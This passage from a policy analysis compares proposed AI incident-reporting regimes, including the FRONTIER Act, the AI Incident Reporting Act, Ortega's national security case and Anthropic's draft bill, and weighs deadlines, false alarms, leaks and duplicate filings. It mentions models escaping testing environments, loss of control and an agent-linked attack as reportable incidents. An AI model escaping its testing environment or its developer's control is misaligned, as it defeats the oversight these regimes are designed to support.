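*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes the broadest trigger. Before publicly releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident.

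Suppose the case claims that the model can't help a programmer without security expertise find and exploit software flaws. If a new test shows that it can, the developer has discovered an incident, even if nobody has attacked anything. The proposal therefore covers new capabilities and failed safeguards without listing them separately. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

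Ortega defends each part by comparing it with American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that AI could soon also cause thousands of deaths in a short time. The comparison supports giving early notice and including near misses, but those industries have more settled ways of recognising a failure. An AI developer would choose the claims in its own case, so it could make modest claims that fewer events would weaken. "Any event" also sets no minimum, so a slightly worse test score might count.

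The duty would start only at public release, so it would not cover Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview before the model was announced. Ortega accepts that developers could in principle write safety cases for internal use as well. Delaney and colleagues' proposal covers internal use, but gives the developer 14 days to write a complete new safety case. The two proposals could be combined, with a short notice due on the first day and the revised safety case two weeks later.

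The framework from Kolt and colleagues is more useful for judging p than for setting d. They suggest that if a developer reports a new cyber or biological capability, national security experts could propose more tests or other controls. They also think cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be better recipients than a single central office. Sending a report to the right specialists makes action more likely, but it also leads to duplicate filings.

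*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, stresses that incident reports also supply evidence for better laws. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early but leave the public exposed if they wait. The decision rule misses this benefit of reporting, because the evidence may be just as useful in a quarterly report as in a same-day notice. The report recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents and decide early how officials will triage it.

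#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It copies much of the state laws' structure. Unlike those laws, it would count loss of control of a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

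These deletions would change the result in two earlier cases. The developer that confirmed a theft of weights on February 3, 2027 would owe a federal report by February 6, although it owed none to the three states. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. If the bill had been law then and the incident had counted as loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 23.

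The bill doesn't define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, reads the term as covering every model that breaks out of its testing environment. It adds that nobody can make a networked environment completely secure, so such escapes could be common. Commerce would need to say whether a blocked attempt counts and whether many similar test runs count as one incident.

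The bill would also require large developers to report a summary of the risks of internal use at least every three months, unless Commerce agreed to another schedule. They would have 30 days to justify a material change to their frameworks, as under the state laws.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a licensed independent verifier, which would report at least every six months. If the verifier determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, renewable on a new finding.

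Under the bill, crossing a capability threshold in testing is not in itself a critical safety incident. Unless the verifier found an imminent risk, OpenAI could have waited to report Astra's result until it released Astra or submitted its next quarterly summary. The AI Incident Reporting Act does cover capabilities, but it requires no periodic report.

#### Anthropic's draft and the rest of the field

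Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

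Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after completing their assessment to report an "imminent enumerated risk", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If an evaluator recognised the danger on day 5 of a 60-day assessment, its report might not be due until day 63. Counting from the evaluator's determination, as the FRONTIER Act does, would make the report due by day 8.

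Under Anthropic's draft, only Commerce could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers against hasty or political orders. It also adds a step between the notice and any action, so a fast notice is less useful unless the court can move equally fast.

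| Proposal | What triggers notice | Deadline | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega | Any event that weakens the national security case | 24 hours from discovery | Coordinate containment, investigate, require improvements |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss-of-control behaviour, weight theft, dangerous capabilities, AI-led research, some near misses | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious risk | Investigate compliance; use reports to respond to a threat |
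| FRONTIER Act | Critical safety incident, without an injury test for weights or loss of control | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours to police if life is in imminent danger | Suspend or restrict a model if catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Critical safety incident; evaluator's finding of imminent risk | 72 hours for the evaluator | Ask a judge to suspend the model |

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act, and that the House could vote in December on a bill combining it with related measures (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In early November, Baker Botts still described several competing proposals in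 Congress.

### False alarms

A developer that must give notice as soon as it can't rule out a dangerous capability will sometimes be wrong. If only one notice in ten proves justified, the expected benefit falls by nine-tenths. In the hypothetical theft case, the expected benefit would be $365,000, still about nine times the cost. A less valuable kind of notice, worth $100,000 if always right, would be worth $10,000 and would fail the cost-benefit test.

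Developers should be able to withdraw a mistaken notice without penalty, as nuclear plants can. The AI Incident Reporting Act directs Commerce to write its rules to accommodate reports filed before the developer knows all the facts.

A false alarm does far more harm if it leads to a suspension. The government has already shown that it can interrupt a developer's business. Anthropic halted access to two models on June 12, 2026 because of export-control restrictions and restored it on July 1, according to The News International. A developer that expects a notice to lead to a suspension will look for reasons not to send one. The law should therefore set a low threshold for notice and a much higher one for a suspension order. The FRONTIER Act mostly does this, since a developer would report any loss of control, but Commerce could suspend a model only for an imminent catastrophic risk.

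### Leaks

An attacker could learn where to look from a notice about a broken safeguard. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the notice leaks and leads to $50 million of damage, its expected cost rises by $50,000, from $40,000 to $90,000. The theft of weights still easily justifies a notice, but a less urgent flaw might not justify one until the developer has repaired it. A first notice can also leave out the method of attack and give only the model, the type of weakness and someone to call.

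The risk of a leak also grows with the number of readers. The FRONTIER Act would limit access at Commerce to staff who need the information, though state attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, Commerce would inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. If Commerce and these ten members each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak would be about 1.1 percent. Congress could oversee the programme almost as well with a short summary that left out the technical details.

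Much like CIRCIA, the AI Incident Reporting Act bars the use of a report as evidence against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Officials could still use the information to respond to a danger.

### Officials who can't act

Fast notice achieves little if it is very unlikely to lead to action. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 doesn't provide for an emergency response or require a developer to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found. California's November recommendations would address part of this by letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they are not yet law.

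Whether a particular notice is worth sending can depend on the government's capacity to act on it. Suppose a safeguard failure would do $10,000 of avoidable harm a day, and a three-day notice costs $40,000. If officials have a 25 percent chance of being able to act, the notice is worth $182,500. If they have a 5 percent chance, it is worth $36,500, which is less than it costs. A government that hires better staff therefore has good reason to ask for more notices, while one that can't should start with the few most serious events.

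Federal funding and legal powers are both uncertain. A House draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year through fiscal 2029 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants officials to be able to press for repairs before a catastrophe is imminent. That power would make notices about failed safeguards and new capabilities much more useful, because most of them will concern serious dangers that are not yet imminent.

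### Duplicate filings

If a model escaped its developer's control and injured somebody, the developer might have to notify California, New York, two offices in Illinois and the EU's AI Office. A federal duty that didn't preempt the state laws would add a sixth recipient. Each filing needs legal review, and the later filings raise p only if their recipients can do something the earlier recipients can't.

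The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state incident-reporting rules, but the AI Incident Reporting Act would not. Business Today reports that Democrats in Congress have largely resisted overriding state AI laws. The states reasonably worry that a weak federal duty could replace a stronger state one.

A common form would remove much of the duplication without settling that dispute. The developer would file once, and each authority would receive the parts it needs. The FRONTIER Act's arrangement for state attorneys general is a step in this direction. But the bill gives Commerce 180 days to build its reporting channel, so Congress should keep the state duties in force at least until that channel works.
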